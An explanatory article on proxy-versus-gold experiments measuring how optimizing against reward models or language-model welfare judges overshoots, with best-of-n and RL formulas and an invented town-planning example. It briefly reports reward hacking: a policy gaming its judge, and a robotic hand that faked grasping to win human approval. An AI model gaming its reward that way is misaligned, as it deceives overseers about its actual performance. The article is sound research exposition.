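# Proxy-versus-gold experiments on judges of human welfare under optimization

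## What a welfare judge is and why optimizing it can go wrong

A welfare judge is a model that scores how good an outcome or an action is for the people it affects. A developer may train a model for this purpose or just prompt a general language model. Suppose a town council has two plans for the same district. One adds a shopping street and a clinic, and the other keeps the allotments and lets residents build what they like on their own plots. The council uses a language model as a welfare judge when it asks the model to score, from 0 to 10, how well off each plan would leave residents.

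Existing systems come close to this. *Intelli-Planner* (Yong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trained a system that assigns a use, such as a school or park, to each plot in a district, and had language models play the city's stakeholders and rate their satisfaction with the plans. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) prompted language models to act as experts on seven dimensions of a good life, such as health and close relationships, and used them to grade the answers of 28 other models.

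A judge can be right about most pairs of plans and still be badly wrong about the one plan, out of ten thousand, that it scores highest. Proxy-versus-gold experiments measure that error by selecting or training for a high score from the judge, then checking the results against a second measure that isn't used in the selection or training.

### The vocabulary of the experiments

The proxy is the score the experimenter optimizes, here the judge's score. The gold standard is a more trusted measure of the same thing, which the experimenter records but does not optimize. For town plans, it might be a survey of residents some years after construction. The design comes from research on chat assistants, where the proxy is usually a reward model, a model trained on comparisons to predict which of two responses people prefer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton,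 2022) established this design, using a larger fixed reward model instead of people as the gold standard.

The base policy is the model that writes the candidates before any optimization. The simplest way to optimize is best-of-n, which draws n candidates from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning instead adjusts the policy's parameters over many rounds so that high-scoring outputs become more likely.

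Optimization pressure means how hard the experimenter has selected or trained for a high proxy score. The usual unit is the KL divergence, a measure in nats of how far the distribution of outputs has moved from the base policy. If a procedure keeps drawing drafts until one lands in the top 1% of proxy scores, the divergence is the negative natural logarithm of 0.01, about 4.6 nats. For best-of-n the formula is

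$$KL = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

which gives 0.64 nats at n = 4, 3.2 at n = 64, 5.9 at n = 1,000 and 10 at n = 60,000. Because the growth is logarithmic, best-of-n gets expensive quickly, and researchers turn to reinforcement learning when they want more pressure. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a post from April 2022, put the typical turning point for reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarization at around 10 nats, after which the true objective began to fall. That figure doesn't transfer to best-of-n. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses up far more divergence for the same improvement, so nats compare runs of one method and not runs of different methods.

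### Comfort and autonomy: an invented example

The town and numbers in this example are invented. Each plan gives residents comfort, c, and autonomy, a, meaning control over their own homes and streets. The budget forces the two to sum to 10. True welfare is √(c × a), so residents need some of both. The judge scores a plan as 0.7c + 0.3a.

| Comfort c | Autonomy a | Judge's score | True welfare |
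|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 4.2 | 4.58 |
| 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 8 | 2 | 6.2 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 0 | 7.0 | 0 |

Since a is 10 − c, the judge's score reduces to 3 + 0.4c, which rises with comfort throughout. True welfare peaks at c = 5 and then falls, slowly at first and then faster. Researchers call what happens between 5 and 10, where the proxy keeps rising while the gold standard drops, overoptimization. Raising c from 3 to 5 adds 0.8 to the judge's score and 0.42 to welfare, while raising it from 8 to 10 adds the same 0.8 to the score but reduces welfare to zero.

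This judge is fairly reasonable. It counts both goods, and at c = 3 and a = 7 it gets the trade-off between them exactly right, because one more unit of comfort is then worth 7/3 as much as one more unit of autonomy, which matches the judge's weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Anyone who tested it on pairs of plans with c between 0 and 5 would find that it ranked every pair correctly.

The low weight on autonomy is plausible. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) tested how well four language models could predict the life satisfaction of 64,000 people in 64 countries from their survey answers. All four gave perceived freedom less weight than it has in the real data, and their errors were largest for the least satisfied people. The models were GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, LLaMA 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, all since superseded, so the size of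 the bias may have changed.

Better weights wouldn't fix the invented judge, because a weighted sum is linear. With unequal weights, its maximum is at one end of the range, all comfort or all autonomy, and with equal weights every plan ties at 5. Hilliard and colleagues avoid this problem by combining their seven dimensions with a geometric mean, the same form as the square root of c times a, so a very low score on one dimension drags down the total. But autonomy has no dimension of its own among the seven, so the geometric mean doesn't directly penalize a plan for low autonomy.

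### Edge instantiation

The slide to c = 10 is a small case of what the AI alignment theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky named edge instantiation. In *Edge instantiation* (2016 or earlier), he defines the problem as follows: the outcome that maximizes a formal goal tends to lie at an extreme edge of the possible outcomes, and the people who wrote the goal would consider it a very unnatural instance of what they wanted, or not an instance at all.

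His main example starts from a proposal by the researcher Bill Hibbard to give an AI the goal of making humans smile, which it could learn from pictures of smiling people. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful enough system would fill the reachable universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. The system could do this without malice or misreading its goal, because the goal rewards the number of smiles regardless of their size, and the most faces fit when each is as small as can still count. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has observed more generally that when an objective depends on only some of the variables, optimizing it will often push the others to extreme values.

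Yudkowsky argues that simple patches, such as forbidding the bad outcome, fail. His example is a machine told to fill a cauldron, which floods the workshop because more water scores higher. If it is forbidden to move more than 50 kilograms, it builds other machines to carry the water. If the score is capped so that four buckets earn full marks, it keeps pouring to raise the chance of a full cauldron from 99.9% to 99.99%. In each case the search moves to the nearest extreme that the patch still allows. Likewise, if the invented town's council adds a rule that autonomy may not fall below 2, the top-scoring plan has autonomy of exactly 2 and welfare of 4.0, still below the 4.58 at c = 3.

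Yudkowsky presents this as a hypothesis, and by a resistant problem he means one that defeats most easy fixes but may still be solvable. He lists possible ways out: a goal that covers everything people care about, an optimizer that doesn't push any stage of its search to an extreme, or an agent that avoids large side effects. The argument also relies on imagined agents far more capable than best-of-n, which picks among written plans and can't build a second machine to carry water. But the geometric part of the argument, that a maximum tends to sit on a boundary, still applies to a welfare judge.

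*Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Sven Neth, examines a mathematical model that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell introduced in 2020. In this model, an outcome has several features, resources are limited, and the proxy leaves some features out. If optimization settles on an outcome that maximizes the proxy, every omitted feature ends up at its lowest possible value, because any resources spent on it could have gone to a feature that raises the score.

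Whether people end up worse off depends on what they already have. In one of Neth's examples, true value is happiness plus beauty, and the proxy counts only happiness. Maximizing happiness brings the total to about 4.25, which is a loss from a start of 3 of each (a total of 6) but a gain from a start of 2 of each (a total of 4). Neth's condition for a loss is roughly that the present situation already contains some omitted good, and that no outcome without that good would be better than the present. This condition seems easy to accept for autonomy in a reasonably free town, but people who have very little autonomy now might be better off under an all-comfort plan.

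The theorem also concerns only where optimization ends up. It gives no information about how far one can go before the turn. (And, strictly, it doesn't cover the invented judge, which includes autonomy and gets the shape wrong. Neth treats a proxy with too simple a formula as a different kind.)

### Four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the adage that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that can produce this effect, which have different implications for a welfare judge.

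**Regressional.** Selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. If the judge's score contains random noise, the highest-scoring plan among a thousand owes its rank partly to quality and partly to luck. Real judges are noisy. *Street-Level AI* (2025) reports that two runs of the same language model could rank the same homeless households for help in markedly different orders. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) tested models as stand-ins for residents in a housing survey. Changing only the order of the questions shifted the best model's estimate of one effect by 0.367, more than the effect itself among human respondents (0.285 in size).

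Ordinary noise in a judge's scores is fairly harmless. Gao and colleagues show that when true value and error are independent and normally distributed, the expected true gain equals the proxy's gain multiplied by the variance of the true value divided by the sum of the two variances. If the variances are equal, each extra point of proxy score brings an expected half point of true value. People benefit less than the score indicates, but more optimization still helps them. A decline in true value therefore needs another cause, such as heavy-tailed errors, which *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows can make optimization harmful.

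In the **extremal** case, selection pushes outcomes into a region where the old relation between measure and goal no longer holds. The comfort-and-autonomy judge fails this way because a straight line that fits well near c = 3 is useless near c = 10. Manheim and Garrabrant call this model insufficiency. They distinguish it from a change of regime, where the relation itself is different in the extreme region, as might happen if a town became so comfortable that outsiders bought up the houses. Gao and colleagues expect extremal effects to be the main reason gold scores fell in their experiments.

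A **causal** failure can occur when a measure and a goal go together but the measure does not bring about the goal, so raising the measure does not advance the goal. The formula for the invented town cannot show this, so the example needs another detail. Councils that consult residents tend to produce better plans, and their plans tend to have an appendix of residents' comments. A judge that has learned to reward the appendix will give a higher score to any plan that adds one, even if c and a do not change.

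In the **adversarial** case, someone with other aims games the measure. A property developer who knows that the council uses the judge can write a plan to score well, for example by describing evictions as relocation support. The policy being trained could in principle game the judge too. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to do this, and warned that the curves they had measured might no longer hold once models could.

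Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, suggest a rough order in which the four types appear as optimization gets stronger: regressional first, then causal, extremal and adversarial. If that is right, good behaviour under light optimization is weak evidence of good behaviour under heavy optimization. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* raises the objections that the adversarial category is too broad to be much use and that the regressional one is some way from what the original law was about. The second objection matters less for experiments than it might seem, because a gold score that only lags behind the proxy looks different on a graph from one that rises and then falls.

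### The question for experiments

The experiments measure the optimization pressure at which the judge's top-scoring outcome stops getting better for people, and how fast it then gets worse. In the invented town, one can calculate both. Suppose the comfort levels of the base policy's drafts are normally distributed with mean 3 and standard deviation 1.5. The highest-scoring of 7 drafts then averages about c = 5, where welfare peaks, at a pressure of 1.1 nats. The highest-scoring of 1,000 averages about c = 7.9, at 5.9 nats. Welfare there is roughly 4.1, and residents would have been better off with a typical unselected draft. The judge still scores this result well above the first, at 6.2 compared with 5.0.

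That calculation needs a formula for true welfare, which nobody has for real people. With a real judge, the experimenter has to optimize against its scores, collect gold scores at each level of optimization, and look for the point where the gold scores start to fall. No published experiment appears to have done this for a judge that reads descriptions of outcomes for people. The closest evidence comes from reward models for chat assistants and from a few studies with measures that resemble welfare.

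## The 2022 experiment with a synthetic gold reward model

Before 2022, researchers had often seen answers get worse when they optimized a reward model too hard, but nobody had carefully measured the decline. Measuring it requires a very large number of gold scores, because the experimenter needs them at every level of optimization pressure and over many prompts, and the differences between answers are often small. Human labels on that scale are expensive. Gao and colleagues avoided the expense by using a larger reward model in place of people, as a synthetic gold standard. Its scores count as the truth in the experiment, and producing more of them takes only computing time.

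### The gold model and the proxies

The three researchers, all at OpenAI, reused the setting of InstructGPT, the company's project to make its GPT-3 language models follow written instructions. The prompts were instructions of many kinds. The base policy was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, which they had already trained on human-written example answers. For the gold standard they took InstructGPT's reward model, with 6 billion parameters. The proxies were GPT-3 models as well, each with an extra output that produces a single number, and they ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. (The team trained two smaller ones too, but dropped them because they did little better than chance.)

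The base policy wrote two answers to the same prompt, and the gold model marked the one it scored higher as preferred. Repeating this gave 100,000 comparisons. The researchers held out 10% for testing and trained the proxies on the rest, so each proxy's only information about the gold model was which answer had won each pair. They then optimized against each proxy, using either best-of-n or proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm, and recorded the gold score during optimization. A town council copying this design would treat one large judge's verdicts on 90,000 pairs of plans as the truth, train a small judge on them, and search for the plans that the small judge scores highest.

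Raw scores from two reward models aren't comparable because each model's zero point is arbitrary. A reward model learns from comparisons, so adding 5 to all its scores wouldn't change its predictions. The researchers therefore shifted every model's scores so that the base policy's answers scored 0 on average. They also scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1, a step they later thought unnecessary.

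The proxies needed a further correction because the gold model always labelled the higher-scoring answer in a pair as the winner, even when the two scores were nearly equal. (The researchers had tried drawing the labels at random in line with the gold model's confidence, but got noisier results.) These labels don't record how close each comparison was, so a proxy's scores can end up too far apart or too close together. The researchers therefore rescaled each proxy until its predicted probabilities best matched the gold model's degrees of preference on a validation set. The proxy–gold gap, which is the difference between the two gains, is meaningful only after this rescaling. They made all these adjustments after the experiments, and for best-of-n the adjustments cannot affect which answer wins, because shifting and stretching a scale doesn't change the ranking.

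### How far best-of-n moves the policy

The KL formula for best-of-n follows from a short calculation. Rank all the answers the base policy might give by proxy score, and let u be an answer's position in that ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single random draw is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n draws has the density n·uⁿ⁻¹, as *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) sets out, which crowds towards 1 as n grows. The KL divergence is the average, over the selected answers, of the logarithm of how much likelier selection has made them:

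$$KL = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \ln n + (n-1)\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln u \, du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

In the last step, the remaining integral equals −1/n. Gao and colleagues took the formula from a footnote in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI study. They call the square root of the divergence d and use it to measure distance. The right-hand column below gives its values.

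| Samples, n | KL in nats | Distance, d |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 |

These figures are, strictly speaking, upper limits. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) disproved the common claim that the formula is exact. Their counterexample is a model with only two possible answers, each with probability one half. Selection can at most return the better answer every time, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however many samples one draws, while the formula gives 5.91 nats at n = 1,000.

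The error comes from drawing the same answer more than once. Beirami and colleagues show that the formula is accurate when every possible answer's probability is far below 1/n², so at n = 1,000 each answer should be much rarer than one in a million. A page of free text easily meets that condition, but a one-word reply may not. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), which compares best-of-n with reinforcement learning for image generators, therefore qualifies the formula with "at most".

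Ties cause the same problem, and they matter for a welfare judge that scores in whole numbers from 0 to 10. Suppose 5% of the base policy's plans earn a 10. Once n is large enough for the sample to include several of them, best-of-n picks among them at random, and the true divergence levels off at −ln 0.05, about 3.0 nats. An experimenter who drew 60,000 plans and took the divergence from the table would believe it was 10 nats.

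### One pool of samples for every n

To find the expected gold score for each n, Gao and colleagues used an estimator from *WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI project in which a model answered questions with the help of a web browser. It is better than the simplest method, which for n = 64 is to draw 64 answers, record the gold score of the one with the highest proxy score, and average the results over many repetitions. That method wastes nearly all the samples and has to be repeated from scratch for n = 65.

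The experimenter draws one pool of N answers, sorts them by proxy score from worst to best, and considers every possible subset of n answers at once. The answer at rank i wins a subset when it belongs to that subset and the other n − 1 members all come from the i − 1 answers ranked below it. The number of ways to choose those members, divided by the number of all subsets, is the weight for that answer's gold score Gᵢ:

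$$\text{expected gold at } n = \sum_{i=n}^{N} \frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}} \, G_i$$

Take a pool of four answers which, in order of rising proxy score, have gold scores of 0, 1, 3 and 2.

| n | Weights on the four answers | Expected gold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0, 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 | 2.17 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1/4, 3/4 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 2.0 |

At n = 2, for example, there are six possible pairs. The proxy picks the answer worth 2 in three of them, the answer worth 3 in two, and the answer worth 1 in one, so the expected gold score is (1 × 1 + 2 × 3 + 3 × 2)/6 = 2.17. Even this small pool shows overoptimization. The expected gold score rises up to n = 3 and falls at n = 4, because the proxy ranks the answer worth 2 above the answer worth 3.

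The estimates are unbiased but not equally reliable. When n equals N, the estimate for a prompt depends on a single answer, which is one reason to average over many prompts. The pool must also contain at least as many answers as the largest n, so reaching an n of 60,000 still means drawing 60,000 answers to each prompt.

*WebGPT* used the estimator with a different substitute for people, a second reward model trained on a separate portion of the human comparisons. This model's scores predicted human preferences well up to n = 64. The researchers expected the scores to overestimate human preference at larger n, because answers selected using one reward model would start to score well due to the other's errors.

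### Two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues worked with the square root of the divergence because KL behaves like a squared distance. If a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 slides along by m, the KL divergence is m²/2, so doubling the shift quadruples the nats. Writing R for the average gold score, with the base policy at 0, they found that two simple formulas fitted their data:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

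The team fitted the coefficients α and β separately for each method. Roughly, α determines how fast the gold score rises at first, and β determines how strongly the curve then bends downward. They found both formulas by testing different curves against their measurements rather than deriving them from theory. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right at very small distances, where its slope becomes infinite, but the alternatives they tried either extrapolated worse or needed an additional coefficient.

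The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so

$$d_{\text{peak}} = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R_{\text{peak}} = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β ln d − β. Setting it to zero gives ln d = α/β − 1, and therefore

$$d_{\text{peak}} = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R_{\text{peak}} = \beta \, e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

(A caption in the paper labels α/2β as the maximum gold score for best-of-n. It is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

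With invented coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n formula gives a peak gold score of 1.25 at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples. At 60,000 samples the score has fallen only to 1.16. It would return to zero, the base policy's level, at d = 5, twice the distance of the peak and four times the nats, but that would take about 200 billion samples. So best-of-n against this proxy would waste a lot of computing without ever doing much harm. Reinforcement learning can go further along its own curve, where the gold score returns to zero at e times the peak distance, or about 7.4 times the nats.

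### Predicting the curve out to 60,000 samples

It isn't hard to fit a formula with two adjustable coefficients to a hump in data one has already seen. The researchers, however, chose the best-of-n formula when their measurements stopped at n = 1,000, just under 6 nats. They then ran an experiment up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the new gold scores followed the curve they had fitted to the earlier data. They describe this as a true advance prediction. For reinforcement learning, they also fitted the curve to the early part of the runs and checked it against the later part, but they don't claim to have chosen that formula before seeing the later data, so this check is weaker.

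The prediction covers a sixtyfold increase in samples, but d rises only from 2.43 to 3.16, or about 30%. This is good evidence for a smooth curve over the range best-of-n can reach, but it doesn't show what happens at several times that distance. The best-of-n formula falls without limit, so it can't hold indefinitely for a gold standard with a lowest possible value, such as a survey scale from 0 to 10.

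*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later applied the formula for reinforcement learning to methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Its gold score was the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers to those in the dataset. The formula fitted this rate about twice as closely as a quadratic in the KL divergence did.

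The proxy scores were harder to model than the gold scores. They grew roughly in proportion to d at large distances, but a straight line fitted them badly, and every fit the team tried underestimated them under stronger optimization. An experimenter can therefore predict the gold score at a given distance more accurately than the gap between the proxy and gold scores.

### Larger proxies and more comparisons

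To study the effect of proxy size, the researchers kept the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and the training set at 90,000 comparisons. Larger proxies led to higher gold scores, and the coefficients changed smoothly, roughly logarithmically with proxy size. For reinforcement learning, one value of α fit every proxy, and only β changed, falling as the proxies grew.

A small decrease in β can move the peak a long way because β appears in an exponent. With α = 1 and β = 0.5 (again invented values), reinforcement learning reaches its best gold score, 1.36, at 7.4 nats. Lowering β to 0.4 moves the peak to 20 nats and raises the score there to 1.79.

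Because these trends are smooth, a developer could train a few small proxies, fit the coefficients, and estimate how far it would be safe to optimize against a larger proxy before training it. But the fit requires gold scores for every small proxy at many levels of optimization pressure. These scores are easy to get from a synthetic gold model, but collecting them from residents of a town would be slow.

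More training comparisons also helped, although the coefficients varied less regularly with the amount of data than with proxy size. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did hardly better than chance. Above that number, all of them improved, and the larger ones generally improved faster. The threshold was about the same for all sizes, although one might expect a larger model to need fewer comparisons before it learned anything. The researchers were wary of that result because it contradicted other findings inside OpenAI and might be specific to their set-up.

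They also checked whether the small training sets simply gave the proxies too few training steps. The measure here is the loss on held-out comparisons, which is 0.693 for a coin toss and lower for better predictions. Averaged over proxy sizes, one pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686. Four passes over the same 2,000 gave 0.684, with no change at all in the gold score after optimization. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655 and a substantially better gold score. So the proxies were short of distinct comparisons, and going over the old ones again was no substitute. (*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) has since proposed a single law for the amount of data and the amount of optimization together.)

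The team guessed that two proxies with the same held-out loss would perform equally well under optimization, even if one was small and trained on plenty of data and the other was large and trained on little. To test this, they compared held-out loss with the gold score at n = 1,000. The results leaned toward the guess, but the team calls the evidence weak. If true, it would be useful, because measuring held-out loss takes almost no compute, while a full optimization experiment takes a great deal.

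### Policy size and the KL penalty

The researchers optimized the 1.2-billion-parameter policy and a 6-billion-parameter one against the same 12-million-parameter proxy. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from optimization. Its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller policy's, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same, although a stronger policy might be expected to find a proxy's weak spots sooner. A 3-billion-parameter proxy gave similar results.

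This is mildly reassuring for anyone who plans to test a welfare judge with a small policy and then use it with a large one, but the experiment compared only two sizes, both tiny by 2026 standards. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) is more optimistic and lists larger policies among the remedies for overoptimization, on the grounds that they have more room to raise the reward while staying close to where they started. Gao and colleagues saw no such benefit in where the peak fell.

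The result on the KL penalty was more surprising. Developers who train with reinforcement learning usually reduce the reward in proportion to the policy's divergence from its starting point, and most think of this penalty as protection against overoptimization. In the 2022 experiments, the penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but didn't measurably improve the gold score. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, with or without a penalty, so the penalty was in effect a way of stopping early.

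A calculation in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* helps explain the comparison with stopping early. Suppose the reward lies between 0 and 1 and the penalty has weight w. If training reaches its optimum, no output can become more than e^(1/w) times as likely as it was under the base model, so the divergence can't exceed 1/w nats. A penalty of weight 0.1 therefore keeps the policy within the first 10 nats of the curve, however long training runs. If the gold score peaks at 7 nats, that limit is too loose, and a developer without gold scores can't tell.

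Lambert writes that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL distance, though it may take more training steps to reach that distance. This contradicts the 2022 finding, and he reports no measurement with the claim. But Gao and colleagues warn that their result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings. They ran their other experiments without a penalty because adding one always widened the proxy–gold gap. PPO itself also keeps each update close to a recent version of the policy. This constraint seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty did, and the team did not know why.

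### Why nats don't compare the two methods

Reinforcement learning uses more divergence than best-of-n, so its gold score also takes more nats to fall. Plotting the two curves on one graph could make reinforcement learning look safer, because it has done less damage at 10 nats.

The conclusion would be wrong, because nats measure change of any kind, including change that has nothing to do with the reward. For example, a policy that writes town plans might choose at random between two spellings of a word ten times per plan. If training happens to fix the spelling in all ten places, the policy moves by 10 × ln 2, or about 6.9 nats, which is further than best-of-1,000 moves it, yet the plans are as good as before. If the judge ignores spelling, best-of-n doesn't change it, since selection only shifts features that go with a higher score. A small, well-aimed change could also alter a policy's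 behaviour a great deal while moving it very few nats.

The two methods also diverge from the base policy differently. Best-of-n always chooses from the base policy's own answers. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the policy that the previous step produced. Without a penalty, the divergence in reinforcement learning grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

The 2020 summarization study had already found the same mismatch with human judges. When best-of-n and PPO reached the same average reward, people rated their summaries about equally good, although the PPO policy had moved further from its starting point. This supports the 2022 result without depending on a synthetic gold standard.

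Gao and colleagues suggest the proxy score as another measure of how much optimization has occurred. The two methods look much more alike when plotted against it, though reinforcement learning starts with a larger proxy–gold gap and later peaks at a higher gold score than best-of-n does. The proxy score is in different units for every judge, so nats remain the better choice for comparing several proxies under one method. A search over written scenarios, which may use neither best-of-n nor reinforcement learning, needs some other measure of optimization pressure.

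### What α and β might mean

The researchers connect their two coefficients with Goodhart's law. If ordinary noise were the only problem, the gold score would rise at a fixed fraction of the proxy's rate. The proxy scores do rise roughly in proportion to d, so how far α falls below the proxy's slope can measure regressional Goodhart. If the proxy gains 1.5 per unit of distance and α is 1, a third of the apparent gain comes from noise.

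They attribute the β term mostly to extremal Goodhart, since optimization produces answers less and less like the ones in the proxy's training comparisons. In their example, longer answers were always better in the training data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length after extra length stops improving the answers. On this reading, β falls as proxies get larger because larger proxies lose less accuracy on unfamiliar answers.

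This reading of the curves is sensible but loose. The proxy's slope isn't constant, as the failed straight-line fits show, so the regressional part has no exact value. Causal failures would also look much like regressional ones in these data, because in both cases the gold score lags behind the proxy score.

The distinction does have a practical consequence for retraining. Suppose a developer stops several times during reinforcement learning, collects fresh gold labels on the policy's current answers, and trains a new proxy. If the total distance d is split into k equal rounds, each round adds (d/k)(α − β ln(d/k)), and the rounds together give

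$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d + \beta \ln k)$$

Using k rounds instead of one would raise the gold score by βd ln k. With α = 1, β = 0.5 and d = 2.72, four rounds would raise it from 1.36 to about 3.2. Retraining reduces the loss from unfamiliar answers but not the part that α captures, so it would not make a noisy judge less noisy. Gao and colleagues did not test this formula. It assumes that the coefficients stay the same across rounds and that distances add up, and they expect it to fail when the rounds become too short.

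### What the gold model leaves out

The main limitation, according to the researchers, is that the experiment measures only the gap between the proxy and the gold model. It can't detect the gap between the gold model's labels and what people actually intend. Human labels can also differ from what people intend. In an earlier experiment on learning from human feedback, a robotic hand learned to look as though it were grasping a ball because the people watching rewarded the appearance of a grasp.

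The paper shows the answers that best-of-n selected with the 1.2-billion-parameter policy and a 12-million-parameter proxy for one prompt, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| n | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
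| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Best-of-n selected the right answer, the sponge, within ten samples but had switched to a wrong one by thirty. The gold score falls and then rises, the reverse of the average pattern, which appears cleanly only over many prompts. In the last row, the gold model scores the pothole above the sponge, so by the experiment's own measure 30,000 samples produced the best answer in the table, although anyone who knows the riddle would choose the sponge.

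The peer-reviewed 2023 version adds that the synthetic method can give only a lower bound on overoptimization. Gao and colleagues expect the method to underestimate it more as the proxy approaches the gold model in size. They also note that different reward models are substantially correlated. In this experiment, the proxies and the gold model also shared an architecture. If a proxy and the gold model make the same mistake, optimization can exploit it and both scores will rise.

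All the curves come from instructions given to a chat assistant, although the team saw visually similar curves with *WebGPT*'s question-answering. For judgments about people's lives, mistakes that the proxy and the gold standard share may matter more than the type of task. If both were language models that Pataranutaporn and colleagues found to underweight freedom, a search could take away the town residents' control over their homes while both scores kept rising.

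## The 2026 experiment on how much preference data supports how much optimization

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the amount of data, so a developer with 5,000 comparisons couldn't use their results to work out how hard to optimize against a judge trained on those comparisons.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, a September 2026 paper by Ali Aouad, Aymane El Gadarri and Vivek Farias of MIT, offers such a formula. M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and K is the KL budget, the largest divergence from the base policy that the developer allows. The best attainable gain in the gold score is then roughly proportional to

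$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\; K\}}$$

Extra optimization soon stops helping when there are few preference comparisons, and extra comparisons don't help much when the KL budget is tight.

### A larger version of the 2022 design

The gold standard is Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The proxies are Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and the base policy is a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 chat model. The gold model is more than 17 times the size of any proxy and comes from a different family, so the gold and proxy models are less likely to make the same mistakes than they were in 2022.

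The prompts were 1,000 opening messages from users of Arena, a website where people compare chat assistants. About a third concerned coding. The base policy wrote 600 responses to each prompt, and the researchers split these into 300 separate pairs, which gave 300,000 comparisons. In one version of the labels, the response with the higher gold score always won. In the other, the researchers drew each label at random, with probabilities set by the score difference, so that a response one point ahead won 73% of the time. This noise flipped 33.6% of the labels.

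The researchers varied M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest training set, with M = 600, covers just two prompts. The resulting law therefore describes data that cover more prompts as they grow. A town council that can collect 600 comparisons couldn't use it to decide whether to divide them among two districts or 600. The number of training steps also grew with M. Each update used 600 comparisons and training made a single pass, so the proxy with M = 600 received one update and the proxy with M = 300,000 received 500. In the 2022 check, repeated passes over the same comparisons didn't help, which suggests that data mattered more than steps, but the check didn't test training as short as a single update.

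For testing, the researchers sampled 8,192 responses from the base policy for each of 128 new prompts. They applied best-of-n up to n = 8,192, about 8 nats, and exponential tilting, which gives every response a weight proportional to e^(β × proxy score). With β = 2, a response one point ahead of another gets 7.4 times its weight. Tilting approximates the policy that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would reach if training worked perfectly. The researchers didn't train any policy, so the experiment doesn't cover problems that arise during real reinforcement learning. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold gain at any level of optimization.

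### How the KL budget limits the gain

The theory replaces chat with a simple selection problem. Each response in a large stock has a gold reward R, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The base policy picks among the relevant responses without knowing their rewards, so it earns μ on average. (*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses a similar model to study catastrophic outcomes.) The gain Δ is the average gold reward of a policy that has seen the comparisons, minus μ.

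The first half of the proof compares this informed policy with the base policy. A standard inequality from information theory says that the average of any quantity f under a new distribution is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the old distribution. Let f be t(R − μ), where t is any positive number. Under the base policy R is an ordinary normal draw, for which the average of e^f is e^(t²σ²/2). The inequality then gives tΔ ≤ K + t²σ²/2, and dividing by t gives

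$$\Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

This is true for every t, so one can pick the t that makes the right-hand side smallest, which is √(2K)/σ. Both terms then equal σ√(K/2), and together they give

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2K}$$

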